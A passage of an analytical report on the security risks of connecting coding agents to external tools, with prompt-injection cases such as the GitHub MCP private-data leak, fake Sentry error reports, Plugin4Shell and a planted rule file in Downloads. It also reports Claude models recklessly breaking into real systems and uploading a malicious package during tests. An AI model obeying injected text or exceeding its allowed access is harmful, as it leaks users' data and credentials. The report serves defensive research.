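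Invariant Labs reports one demonstration, with Claude 4 Opus, and gives no success rate. The company also sells a product that enforces the kind of rule it recommends. Neither point changes the lesson about access, because the agent could publish private data only after someone had given it permission to read that data.

The NSA calls the arrangement "blanket access", under which the server's tools may be able to read and write across a user's public and private repositories. Users can instead create a fine-grained GitHub token that works only for selected repositories. If the token had covered only the public repository, GitHub would have refused the agent's requests for private files. The agent would still have read the malicious issue, and could still have damaged the public project if the token allowed writing.

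A read-only token for every repository would have given weaker protection. It would have blocked the pull request, but the private information would still have entered the model's context. A coding agent with a shell and network access could then have sent that information out another way.

Narrow tokens are inconvenient for a developer who works on many repositories. Invariant Labs suggests a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. The agent keeps its broad token, but a checking program outside the model stops it from reading one repository and writing to another. This works only for calls that pass through the program, so it would not cover commands the agent runs from the shell.

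If the developer had already logged in to GitHub's command-line program with access to the same repositories, an agent with a shell could have read the issue and published the private data without any MCP server.

### What GitHub has changed

GitHub has since added several protections, but most of them would not have stopped this demonstration. In August 2025, it announced that its remote server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as keys and passwords (GitHub, 2025). The server blocks calls that contain them by default, though the user can usually override the block. This check would have let a salary through because it is not a credential. In May 2026, GitHub also made tools for scanning code for secrets generally available through the server, for repositories with its Secret Protection product (GitHub, 2026).

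In December 2025, GitHub (2025) changed the server to remove invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default, as a defense against prompt injection. This makes it harder to hide instructions from a person who reads the same issue. But the demonstration's instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, were in ordinary visible English.

The other change, lockdown mode, would have stopped the attack. GitHub's *GitHub Lockdown Mode* explains that in public repositories, the server then shows the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the code directly). An outsider's issue would have produced an error instead of reaching the model.

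Lockdown mode is optional, and it removes much of the reason to connect an agent to a public issue tracker, because a maintainer who wants help sorting bug reports from strangers can't hide those reports from the agent. The mode also has no effect on private repositories, which can contain text from outsiders, for example when a company turns customers' emails into issues. On servers shared by several users, the filter's checks relied on the first user's credentials and could fail completely once that user's token expired, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server*. Version 1.1.2 fixes this.

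In January 2026, GitHub (2026) began hiding tools that a user's classic token, the older and broader kind, doesn't have permission to use. This avoids failed calls but doesn't reduce the token's permissions. Classic permissions are also coarse. The tool that lists pipelines and the one that starts them require the same permission, according to GitHub's documentation for version 1.4.0 of the server (2026). To limit the agent to reading, a user has to either turn on the server's read-only mode, which removes every tool that can write, or use a fine-grained token.

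The defaults in that version, from June 2026, still include tools that read and write repositories and issues. GitHub advises users to grant only necessary permissions and to keep separate tokens for separate projects, but leaves both steps to them. In July 2026, Levi reported in *GitLost* a similar disclosure outside that server, through the automation product GitHub Agentic Workflows, where the agent had read access to an organization's private repositories.

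### How authority adds up across tools

When several tools are available to one agent, an attacker who misleads it gains what Shen and colleagues call the union of their capabilities. The number of ways to steal data can grow faster than the number of tools, because any private source can combine with any way out:

routes = private sources × ways out

Suppose an agent can read two private sources and has one way to send data out. That gives two routes by which private data could leave. If the developer adds a chat server that holds private messages and can also send them, the agent has three sources and two ways out, or six routes. Only one of the four new routes stays within the chat server. The other three combine it with something the agent already had, so a reviewer who checks the chat server alone would miss them. The new routes matter less if the agent's shell can already contact any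 address, because the agent could send data from the original sources anywhere even without the chat server.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a study of 1,360 MCP servers, found that 121 take in outside content, 149 reach private data and 89 have network access. Each of these abilities may therefore be uncommon in individual servers.

Between 7 and 11 per cent of servers had each ability. The counts are approximate, since the study also reports 370 servers with at least one risky tool, which is more than the three groups combined. Despite these low shares, if a coding agent's shell already supplies the other two parts of the trifecta, connecting any one of the 121 servers that take in outside content could complete it.

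Tools within a single server can also combine to create a security problem. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the source code of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, about nine per server. Its system, which uses a language model and a series of automatic checks, reported 27,123 possible security problems, of which 8,422 (31 per cent) involved a chain of tools. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. The first tool checks only the command's wording, so an attacker can put the forbidden action in a file and have the agent run the file.

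The researchers checked 150 reports from 100 servers by hand and confirmed 105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. The last tool did not produce the harmful effect alone in any of those 19 cases. Twenty chains is a small sample, and the 31 per cent figure is a share of the system's reports rather than of servers. The example also matters little if the agent's own shell is unrestricted. It matters more if the developer has sandboxed the shell and the server runs outside the sandbox.

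An agent can have this kind of combination without external servers. Goel gave a GPT-5.1 agent five tools: reading files, writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. In a scenario where a pipeline script sent secrets out, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs without added protections. In another, it used the shell in 40 per cent of runs even though the file tools were enough. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these problems, so the rates don't predict how often the problems occur in normal work.

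### How much access servers ask for

The clearest evidence of excess permissions concerns databases. *MAP* (Ma, Dai et al., 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect to SQL databases, comparing the access each server's setup instructions request with the operations in its code. It used three levels of access: reading, changing data and administration. In 207 servers (81.5 per cent), the instructions requested a higher level than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven servers explicitly requested full administrative rights, and 31 of those contained only operations that read data or add records. One recommended an account with unrestricted access, although its code only read three tables of descriptive information.

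The 81.5 per cent figure leaves out operations that the researchers could not count because they appear only when the server runs. Some servers, for example, run whatever query the model writes, so they may use more of their access than their code suggests. The study also measures the access that server developers request, and a careful user can grant less by ignoring the instructions and creating an account with fewer permissions.

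Ma and colleagues also showed the danger of surplus permissions by giving an administrator's credential to a reporting server that was only supposed to read data. Hostile text in the agent's context led the agent to choose an administrative operation, which deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database logged this as a valid action by an authorized account. A separate account with read-only rights would have prevented the deletion. The researchers' system, which blocks operations outside a server's assigned role, preserved normal behaviour across 123 working servers and reduced median throughput by 13.6 per cent. It can't restrict which tables a server reads, so it protects data better against destruction than against theft.

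Excess permissions can also build up after installation. Shen and colleagues point out that servers request more permissions as they gain features, but nobody revokes the old ones when a feature is removed.

Tools that directly change something in an outside system rose from 27 to 65 per cent of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. These figures come from Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools in public MCP server repositories, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). The analysis covers MCP in general, so the share for coding agents may differ.

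### What developers put in their configuration files

Repositories give a partial view of what developers set up. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 public repositories with agent setups made up of at least two kinds of component, such as skills and server settings. Of these, 1,063, or 40 per cent, had MCP configuration. The researchers looked for skipped precautions as well as broad permissions:

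| Setting | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skill that approves broad tool use in advance | 3.8% | 5.1% |

If a package has no fixed version, a later installation can fetch different code from what the developer reviewed. The other two settings do not require an MCP server, and they let an agent run many commands without asking. The sample favours repositories that advertise their agent tooling, and the researchers did not measure which permissions took effect on anyone's machine.

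Few agent configuration files state permissions explicitly. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found them in 31 of 6,145 such files (0.5 per cent), compared with 33 per cent of 24,436 files that configure GitHub's automated pipelines. This difference is weaker evidence of poor security than it appears, because the agent files include Cursor rules and Copilot instructions, which mainly guide the model, and developers may set permissions elsewhere.

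These files can also contain credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, 2,117 of them valid. It partly attributes this to popular setup guides that tell users to put keys directly into the file. Google API keys were the most common at 19.2 per cent, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14 per cent. The next three types were keys for web search and data collection services. A stolen search key mostly costs its owner money, but a stolen connection string can give an attacker access to the database's records.

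GitGuardian gives these totals without the number of files it searched, so they don't show how common the mistake is. Two smaller studies do report how many servers or configurations they checked. Ma and colleagues found hardcoded credentials in 46 of their 254 database servers, or 18.1 per cent. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found nine GitHub tokens among 5,659 configurations published on one server directory, or about 0.2 per cent. The second study counted only one kind of credential, in example configurations meant for the public to read, which may explain much of the difference.

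### Permissions in actual use

None of these studies reports how many servers a typical coding-agent user enables, or what share of the granted permissions the agent never needs. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, with 78,302 possible server projects and 16,165 repositories that appear to use MCP. It contains 9,200 entries in which a repository names a server, and the researchers matched 5,975 of them to a known project. They warn that an entry shows that a link is configured, not that the server is used, and they have not yet measured how accurate the matches are.

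A configuration file usually doesn't show a token's permissions either, because the service that issued the token stores them. Two developers can publish identical settings for the GitHub server while one uses a token for a single repository and the other a token for a whole company. Approval choices are only partly visible. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some settings in repositories indicate how much autonomy an agent has, and that some developers publish their personal settings in separate repositories. These developers may not be typical, and companies' private setups aren't public.

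The largest gap in these studies is that none compares a developer's MCP permissions with the logins already on the same machine, so their data can't show how much access MCP adds for even one real user. The 81.5 per cent of database servers that request too much access could add a lot or very little, depending on how many of their users already keep the same database password on their laptops.

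## Published flaws and incidents, with and without external tools

Vulnerability disclosures and incident reports also provide evidence of where agents fail. The main questions about each case are whether the attack would work on an agent to which the user had added nothing, and whether anyone besides a researcher has carried it out. Most of the cases here date from 2026, and most come from companies that sell protection for agents.

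### Cases that need an added tool

The Sentry service collects error reports from running software. Outsiders can submit reports by design, because the software that sends them often runs in a visitor's browser. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 9, 2026) showed that a false report could lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. The developer only had to ask the agent to fix recent errors, which it read through Sentry's MCP server. The attacker's code could reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. Tenet calls the attack agentjacking.

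According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time under controlled conditions, and it worked on Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. Agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet also counted 2,388 organizations to which an outsider could send a false error report (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). The attack also requires a developer who has connected a coding agent to Sentry, and the count doesn't show how many of these organizations have one.

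According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, real developers' agents at more than 100 companies ran test code from Tenet, an outside security company.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. Sentry declined to fix it at the root, calling that "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one string. Tenet argues that the attack can now be stopped only when the agent acts, and it sells protection that works at that point. Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, covered the company's launch eight days after the disclosure.

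As in the GitHub server case, the harm came from text that the server delivered as intended. Agentjacking is therefore good evidence that connecting an agent to external tools adds risk, but poor evidence of a flaw in MCP itself.

Attackers can exploit Plugin4Shell, a flaw that the security company AIR disclosed on September 17, only if the developer has added a plugin. Marketplaces protect users by tying each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not confirm that the code they installed was the reviewed version. Whoever controlled a plugin's source could substitute other code, which would run on the developer's machine with the developer's access. The attack required no further action from a developer who had the plugin.

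Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that, as of September 21, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

The flaw meant that a team could review a plugin, approve one version and still receive different code, which defeated a precaution that careful organizations rely on. But not all plugins connect the agent to an outside service, so Plugin4Shell is evidence about the risk of installing other people's code, which is only one of the risks of connecting to an outside service. AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, says that customers using both were unaffected.

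### Cases that need none

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on coding agents doing security work. The user asks Claude Code or Codex to assess the code of an open-source library, and text inside the library leads the agent to run the attacker's program. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Cyber Security News' *Cyber AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be Hijacked* (2026) adds that the attack requires no plugins or MCP servers, and that it succeeded in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's automatic review.

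This result, which AI Now calls Friendly Fire, qualifies Trajectory Labs' encouraging figures for those modes. Those figures came from attacks through a browser tool. AI Now instead placed its text in the code the user had asked the agent to examine, where an instruction to run something looks more natural. The demonstration shows that the classifiers can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

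A field test in September 2026 needed only an agent that could read websites and install software. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes the test, in which researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. Some sites publish files for AI models to read, and on 120 sites, about 2 per cent of the domains, these files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers claimed a handful of the names and published packages that would contact their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. An attacker could have claimed the same names, even if the agent's owner had not added any tools.

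Attackers have also used coding agents without misleading a model. *i handed claude code the keys*, a developer's post, describes malware that spreads through software packages, collects credentials, and hides in a project's startup settings. After a user deletes the infected package, the malware runs again when they open the project in an editor or start an agent session there. The agent's program runs the command because it is in the settings file, so a model that resisted every injection would not stop it. The post is one person's account, but it cites separate analyses by three security companies.

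### Cases that mix the two

At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated development workflow, with outcomes including stolen credentials and code execution. Such an attack doesn't require an MCP server, but it does require a workflow that gives an agent issues written by strangers. It would therefore be included in a count of attacks through outside services but not in a count of MCP flaws.

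In late October, a malicious version of the Claude Code extension for editors appeared briefly in Cursor's marketplace and gave attackers a way to log in remotely to developers' machines, according to Trent (2026) in *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain*. The victims had installed outside software, but the attack didn't depend on access to any outside service, which makes it closer to ordinary malware distributed under a trusted name.

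An application starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. In April, OX Security argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that this part of MCP's design is a systemic vulnerability, because anyone who can change the setting can run any command on the machine. The company estimated that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable. It ran commands on six live platforms and got a trial malicious entry into nine of 11 MCP directories.

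OX began asking Anthropic to change the protocol in November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). OX says Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, that the design was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking what goes into the settings. Shopifreaks' *Security researchers say a design flaw in Anthropic’s MCP protocol* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its security guidance to advise caution with this way of starting servers but did not change the protocol.

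Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because any program that starts another one has to run a command, and a developer who writes the setting has chosen what to run. The danger comes from products that let someone else supply the setting. OX proposes that the official software kits accept only commands from an approved list, which would protect users of carelessly built products but restrict developers who want to run commands that aren't on the list.

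OX lists ten affected products, and only one, the editor Windsurf, is used mainly for coding. When OX published, three of the ten had patches, one had a warning, and OX had reported the flaws in the other six, including Windsurf. In Windsurf, an injection could let an attacker run code without any action by the user. OX names Cursor in its summary as open to the same kind of attack, but limits this to Windsurf in its FAQ. It describes Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable only if the user takes some action.

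Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* explains that such attacks don't require a connection the developer chose, because text in a project can lead the agent to change the editor's MCP settings as soon as the developer opens the project.

### The planted file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes the clearest case of the overlap, from October. The company says it stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine just before the agent installed a package already known to be malicious. The agent was following an instruction in a rule file in the Downloads folder.

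Forever blocked the package before any code ran. Trent writes that the attack succeeded, which is true only in the sense that the agent followed the attacker's instructions. Nobody knew how the file had reached the machine. Forever showed that a website can place a file in the Downloads folder without a click, but not that this happened here.

The company then reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 per cent of attempts, according to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). The planted file made the agent rewrite its own configuration, and Forever says this included registering an MCP server. The attacker could then install malware or use the agent's login token to take over the user's account.

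The attack therefore begins with a standalone agent and a text file, and it can end with the agent connected to a server the attacker chose. It can reasonably be classed with the repository attacks, based on how the attacker got in, or with the MCP attacks, based on the tools in place when the damage occurs. An agent counts as reliably standalone only if it can't change its own settings, and the protection Plaskett described for these settings evidently has gaps.

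Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. This seems too strong, because a vendor could have its agent ignore such files in Downloads or ask the user about them separately. The package is no longer on npm, the public registry that carried it, but a similar file could name another package.

About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. The customers appear to be companies, so the figure may include companies where only one employee does this, and it doesn't mean that half of all developers do.

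### Demonstrations and harm

Most of these attacks have gone no further than a researcher's test:

| Case | Works if the user has added nothing? | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Agentjacking | No | Researchers' code ran at real companies |
| Plugin4Shell | No | Demonstration |
| Friendly Fire | Yes | Demonstration |
| Unregistered packages named on websites | Yes | Researchers' package ran on an outside machine |
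| Malware in agents' startup settings | Yes | Attackers used it |
| Flaws triggered by a GitHub issue | Depends on the workflow | Demonstration |
| Commands in MCP settings | Sometimes | Researchers ran commands on live platforms |
| Malicious editor extension | No | Attackers used it |
| Planted file in Downloads | Yes | Attackers tried it; Forever blocked it |

In the three cases with real attackers, the attack came through a software package, an editor extension or a planted file, and none depended on a service that the user had connected. This set is small and depends on what companies chose to publish, so it does not show that attackers leave MCP servers alone. Agentjacking would also be hard to notice because every step uses access that someone has granted, and Tenet reports that standard security tools did not detect it. A false error report may be visible only to the company that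 received it, unlike malware in a public package, which anyone can examine.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

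The models got out of the test through an open network connection. An agent with only a shell can have one too, so the incidents are not evidence for or against adding external tools. They do support isolating agents, since a working block on network access would have kept the models inside the test whatever they believed about it.

### What surveys of servers and developers add

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched in July 2026 for MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet, confirmed 640 and tested 414. Of those tested, 380 (91.8 per cent) did not use OAuth, the sign-in standard on which MCP bases its authorization rules. Across the 640 servers, Padilla found 687 tools advertised as able to run shell commands without requiring a credential.

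Some servers without OAuth still used fixed tokens or keys, although some of the tokens were empty or easy to guess. In one of the four scans, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23 per cent) let callers use their tools with no credential at all. In the discussion, Padilla nevertheless treats 91.8 per cent as the share of servers without authentication. The selection also pushed that figure up, because for ethical reasons Padilla tested only servers that answered without a login, which excluded those that refused every probe.

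The count of 687 shell tools also needs careful interpretation. One server can offer several, so fewer servers are involved, and Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and inputs. Some may run commands in a disposable environment that the operator meant to offer. Others probably let anyone who finds them run commands on the operator's machine.

These results exclude local servers, which coding-agent users typically install and which outsiders can't contact over the internet. Padilla estimates that local servers may make up most MCP deployments. The 640 servers are also about 3 per cent of the more than 21,000 internet-facing servers that the scanning company Censys detected in May. Many of the 640 looked like experiments, and 193 of the 464 servers in one scan were gone three days later.

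The survey also focuses on risks to servers more than to the developers whose agents use them. Padilla asked what a stranger could do to a server, and excluded attacks that mislead an agent through a document. If a company leaves a shell tool open to the internet, its own machine is the first thing at risk. A developer whose agent uses that server is at risk too, because an intruder could change what it sends back, but the survey doesn't show how many developers use any of these servers. The finding most relevant to them is that 47 of the 414 servers showed signs of tool poisoning, though Padilla warns that such counts come from automatic checks whose accuracy hasn't been measured.

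In *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), the security company Snyk reports that 50.8 per cent of the developer setups it scanned had at least one MCP server. Among developers with servers, the 1 per cent with the most ran 13 or more.

One in seven developers with an MCP server had at least one security finding in their setup, and one in 12 had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. Across the whole sample, including developers with no server, the shares were about 7 and 4 per cent. The scan also found 392 prompt injections in tool descriptions. If many developers had installed the same server, one description could account for a large share of the injections.

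A finding is something a scanner flagged, not proof of an attack or data loss. Snyk gives no matching rate for developers without MCP servers, who may have risky rule files, skills or permissions of their own. The one-in-seven figure therefore measures only how often MCP setups have problems, not whether people who use MCP have more problems overall.

Snyk sells a product that finds and manages MCP servers and skills, and the sample includes early adopters of it. They may be more careful than other developers, or may have signed up because they run many tools, so the sample could be biased in either direction.

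According to a report by the security company Check Point, cited in SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), detected attempts at indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1 per cent of all the prompts the company observed. The figure doesn't separate injections that arrived through an added tool from those in a repository or on a web page, and better detection could account for part of the rise.

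### Why counts of flaws can't give relative risk

It is tempting to count the cases that need a connection, count those that don't, and compare the two. The number of published cases depends on more than the danger:

published cases = number of users × chance of a case per user × chance that someone finds and publishes it

Comparing the risks of connected and standalone agents requires knowing how many users each group has and how likely a case in each group is to be found and published. Suppose the two groups have equal numbers of users, but researchers are three times as likely to find and publish a case involving a connected agent. If there were 12 published cases involving connected agents and six involving standalone ones, the true risk for connected agents would be two-thirds of that for standalone agents, despite the higher count. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured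 the real ones.

Snyk's sample was split almost evenly between developers with and without an MCP server, but it may not represent developers in general. Even if it does, it doesn't measure how much each group uses its agents. A developer who has connected five services may also run the agent all day, which creates more opportunities for every kind of attack.

The two lists sort cases by what the attack requires, not by which tools the victim had. Friendly Fire, for example, needs no connection but would work just as well on a connected agent, and its victims would appear under "no connection needed" whatever tools they had. The lists therefore show which attacks a developer would avoid by removing a tool, but not how often developers with or without external tools are attacked successfully.

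Research attention is also uneven. NCC Group's white paper listed 29 flaws without covering MCP servers, while Padilla examined only MCP servers and reported 68. These totals reflect what each source examined more than which part of an agent's setup is weaker.

The number of flaws depends on how they are counted. OX attributes at least ten CVEs, the public identifiers for software flaws, to a single design decision. Its list has ten entries but only nine different CVEs, because two products share one. Plugin4Shell is also one design error, repeated in four agents, and could count as one flaw or four. Kwon reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for the attack on MCP settings in their own tools, on the grounds that changing the settings file requires the user's permission. A database search for this attack would therefore miss those tools.

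Disclosure is selective in other ways. When Padilla wrote up the survey, 49 of the 68 flaws were still under embargo to give the servers' maintainers time to fix them. Security companies have reason to publish attacks that their products stop, but companies that lose data to a misled agent have little reason to disclose it. Forever's case became public because its software recognized a package already on record as malicious. If the attacker had used a new package, the software might not have raised an alert, and the case might not have been reported.

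## What evidence would measure the difference

The three views would be easier to judge with separate figures for how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much harm they could do. The first figure can come only from records of real use, but the second can come from a controlled experiment and the third from an inventory of the agent's access. Researchers have published methods for both the experiment and the inventory, but apparently nobody has applied them to the same coding agent before and after a developer connected it to an outside service.

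### Counting what an attacker could use

Security researchers measured attack surfaces long before coding agents existed. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, list the resources through which data enters or leaves a program and sort them into methods, channels and data. Methods are code that receives or sends data. Channels are the connections an attacker could use to reach those methods, such as network sockets. Data items, such as files and cookies, persist between runs, and an attacker may also be able to read or write them.

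Each resource counts for more if an attacker could do more damage with it, and for less if it takes more effort to reach:

contribution of a resource = damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs to use it. The result is three totals, one each for methods, channels and data. Manadhata and Wing assume that every resource has a flaw an attacker can exploit, because nobody can reliably predict which ones do. The totals therefore depend on a program's design, not on the quality of its code or the skill of its attackers.

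"An Attack Surface Metric" applies its metric to pairs of similar programs. ProFTPD, a file-transfer server designed to be more secure than the older Wu-FTPD, had the smaller total for methods. Most of the security patches the paper examines in programs such as Firefox also reduced the measurement. These results are reasonable evidence that the metric reflects real security differences in ordinary software, but the paper doesn't test it on anything like a language model.

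For a coding agent, the methods would include every built-in and connected tool, each with the privileges of the account or token it uses. The channels would include the links to MCP servers and any network access the shell has. The data would include rule files, settings, stored memories and issue comments. Someone would have to find out who can write to each item and how easily. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) provides a checklist for the MCP part, covering tool definitions and results, the client-server link, the server itself, and the ways servers and tools combine.

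Manadhata and Wing prove that if a new version of a program only adds resources to the old one, it has a larger attack surface and allows more attacks. Adding a server to an agent and changing nothing else therefore can't make the attack surface smaller. The proof doesn't establish the size of the increase, which is what people disagree about. It also doesn't cover a developer who replaces a command-line login with a narrow server, because that removes some resources and adds others. Whether the attack surface grows or shrinks in that case depends on how the resources are weighted.

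Manadhata and Wing call the choice of those numbers subjective and note that a program with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 gets a higher total than a program with a single entry point of weight 999, although the first seems safer. They don't expect this to matter in practice, because they compare only similar programs in the same environment. But an unrestricted shell is much like the single entry point of weight 999, and a server with dozens of minor tools is like the program with 1,000 entry points. Adding up resources also misses dangerous combinations of tools.

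### A score for attacks

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, score attacks instead of systems. They describe 31 types of attack on agents that use MCP and give 27 of them an "attack efficacy" score, which ranges from 1 to 10. The score has four ingredients: how often the attack succeeded in ten runs, its risk level on a seven-level scale, whether its effects persist (1 point or 2), and how difficult it is (1 to 3 points). After putting these on a common scale, with easier attacks counting for more, they calculate:

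efficacy = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × risk level + w₃ × persistence + w₄ × ease

A statistical formula sets the four weights. It gives more weight to an ingredient that separates the attacks on the list more sharply. This looks objective, but how sharply an ingredient separates the attacks on a list has nothing to do with how much harm they cause. People also had to choose the risk levels and award the points for persistence and difficulty. Four of the scores show how much depends on those choices:

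| Attack | Success rate | Risk level | Persistence | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to files | 100% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8.38 |
| Retrieving files | 100% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.85 |
| Hijacking the agent's goal | 90% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8.08 |
| Deleting files | 90% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8.08 |

The ratings for adding to files and retrieving them differ only in persistence, which more than doubles the score. Guo and colleagues treat retrieval as having only immediate consequences, but it includes the theft of keys, which an attacker can use until someone revokes them. Counting that as a lasting effect would raise retrieval's score from 3.85 to 8.38. Success rates matter much less. Judging by the other scores, an attack that works ten times out of ten scores only about two points higher than one that works three times.

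Hijacking and deletion have the same score even though deletion is rated more difficult. Elsewhere in the results, the same increase in difficulty lowers the score by 1.6 points. A fixed weighted sum can't produce both results, so the deletion score is probably a mistake and should be about 6.5.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the score couldn't settle the disagreement, because it ranks attacks on agents that already use MCP. Its separate components are more useful than the total, since readers can decide for themselves how much each one matters.

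### What an inventory should contain

The evidence on exposure falls under three heads:

| | What to record | What a simple count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | Sources of text that outsiders can write, tools, and ways to send data out | How easily an outsider can write to each source, and which tools the agent could then use |
| Permissions | Rights granted, rights used, approvals asked for and approvals given | Rights that come from logins on the machine, and whether anyone read the prompts |
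| Data access | Records the agent can reach, their sensitivity, and whether it could reach them before | The difference between a thousand public issues and a thousand medical records |

Recording the rights an agent is granted and the rights it uses can reveal excess authority. Goel models an agent as a language model, a set of tools, an environment and the authority available to it, and attributes the risk to authority beyond the minimum the task requires. A log of tool calls shows which rights the agent used, but an unused right may still be necessary. For example, an agent may need permission to restore backups even if it does so only once a year.

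*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) measures both excess access and the withholding of tools that the agent needs. For excess access, it counts the visible tools that can change something and those that are visible before the agent is authorized to use them. For withholding, it reports how often the next tool the task requires is available and how many tasks fail because a necessary tool never appeared. Without the withholding measures, a setup could get an excellent security result by blocking nearly everything.

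Researchers can't fill in the permissions part of the inventory from product documentation alone. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for ten security mechanisms, such as network isolation and restrictions on MCP tools, in 40 coding agents. Of the 400 combinations, it confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, but could not determine the other 112. Closed-source products had more undetermined cases. About half of the confirmed mechanisms were off by default, so a developer whose product has a sandbox may not be using it. The paper also found cases where the agent could reach a forbidden operation by another route, so researchers have to test the settings as well as read them.

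The easiest measurement to leave out is whether the agent could already reach a record before the integration was added. To find out, a researcher would have to turn off the integration's server and check what the agent can read with the logins already on the machine.

### The same agent with and without connections

To measure how often attacks succeed, a researcher would keep the model, the agent program, the tasks and the permissions of the built-in tools the same. Only the agent's route to an outside service would change. Using an issue tracker as the example, four versions of the test (usually called arms) would cover all three comparisons:

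| Arm | How the agent gets the issue | What comparing it with the MCP arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools only | The user pastes the text the task needs | Effect of connecting |
| MCP | It calls a tracker server | – |
| Direct calls | It calls the same functions, built into the agent program | Effect of the protocol |
| Command line | It runs the tracker's program from the shell | Effect of substitution |

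Existing studies provide most of the methods needed to measure the difference. Maloyan and Namiot have compared MCP with direct calls. Zhu and colleagues turned security settings on and off in six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. Their 23 coding tasks put malicious material in places such as the repository, tool interfaces and external services, and a program checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack took effect. The same design would work if a connection were turned on and off instead of a security setting.

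Repeating the comparison in several agent programs would also help. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of this kind of attack did not run the same model through different frameworks. Those studies therefore can't separate the model's own resistance from the surrounding program's checks.

The results could support any of the three views. If attacks succeeded in 2 per cent of runs with only built-in tools and 10 per cent with the server, the server would account for 80 per cent of the connected agent's attack success rate, as people who blame connections would expect. If the figures were 10 and 11 per cent, most of the exposure would exist without the server. To test the view that permissions matter more, the researcher would repeat both arms with narrow and broad permissions and check whether narrowing them reduced successful attacks more than removing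 the server did.

Zhu and colleagues have already measured the permissions side of that test. When they turned on automatic approval, attack success rose from 29.2 to 95.6 per cent. No comparable figure exists for adding a connection to the same agents.

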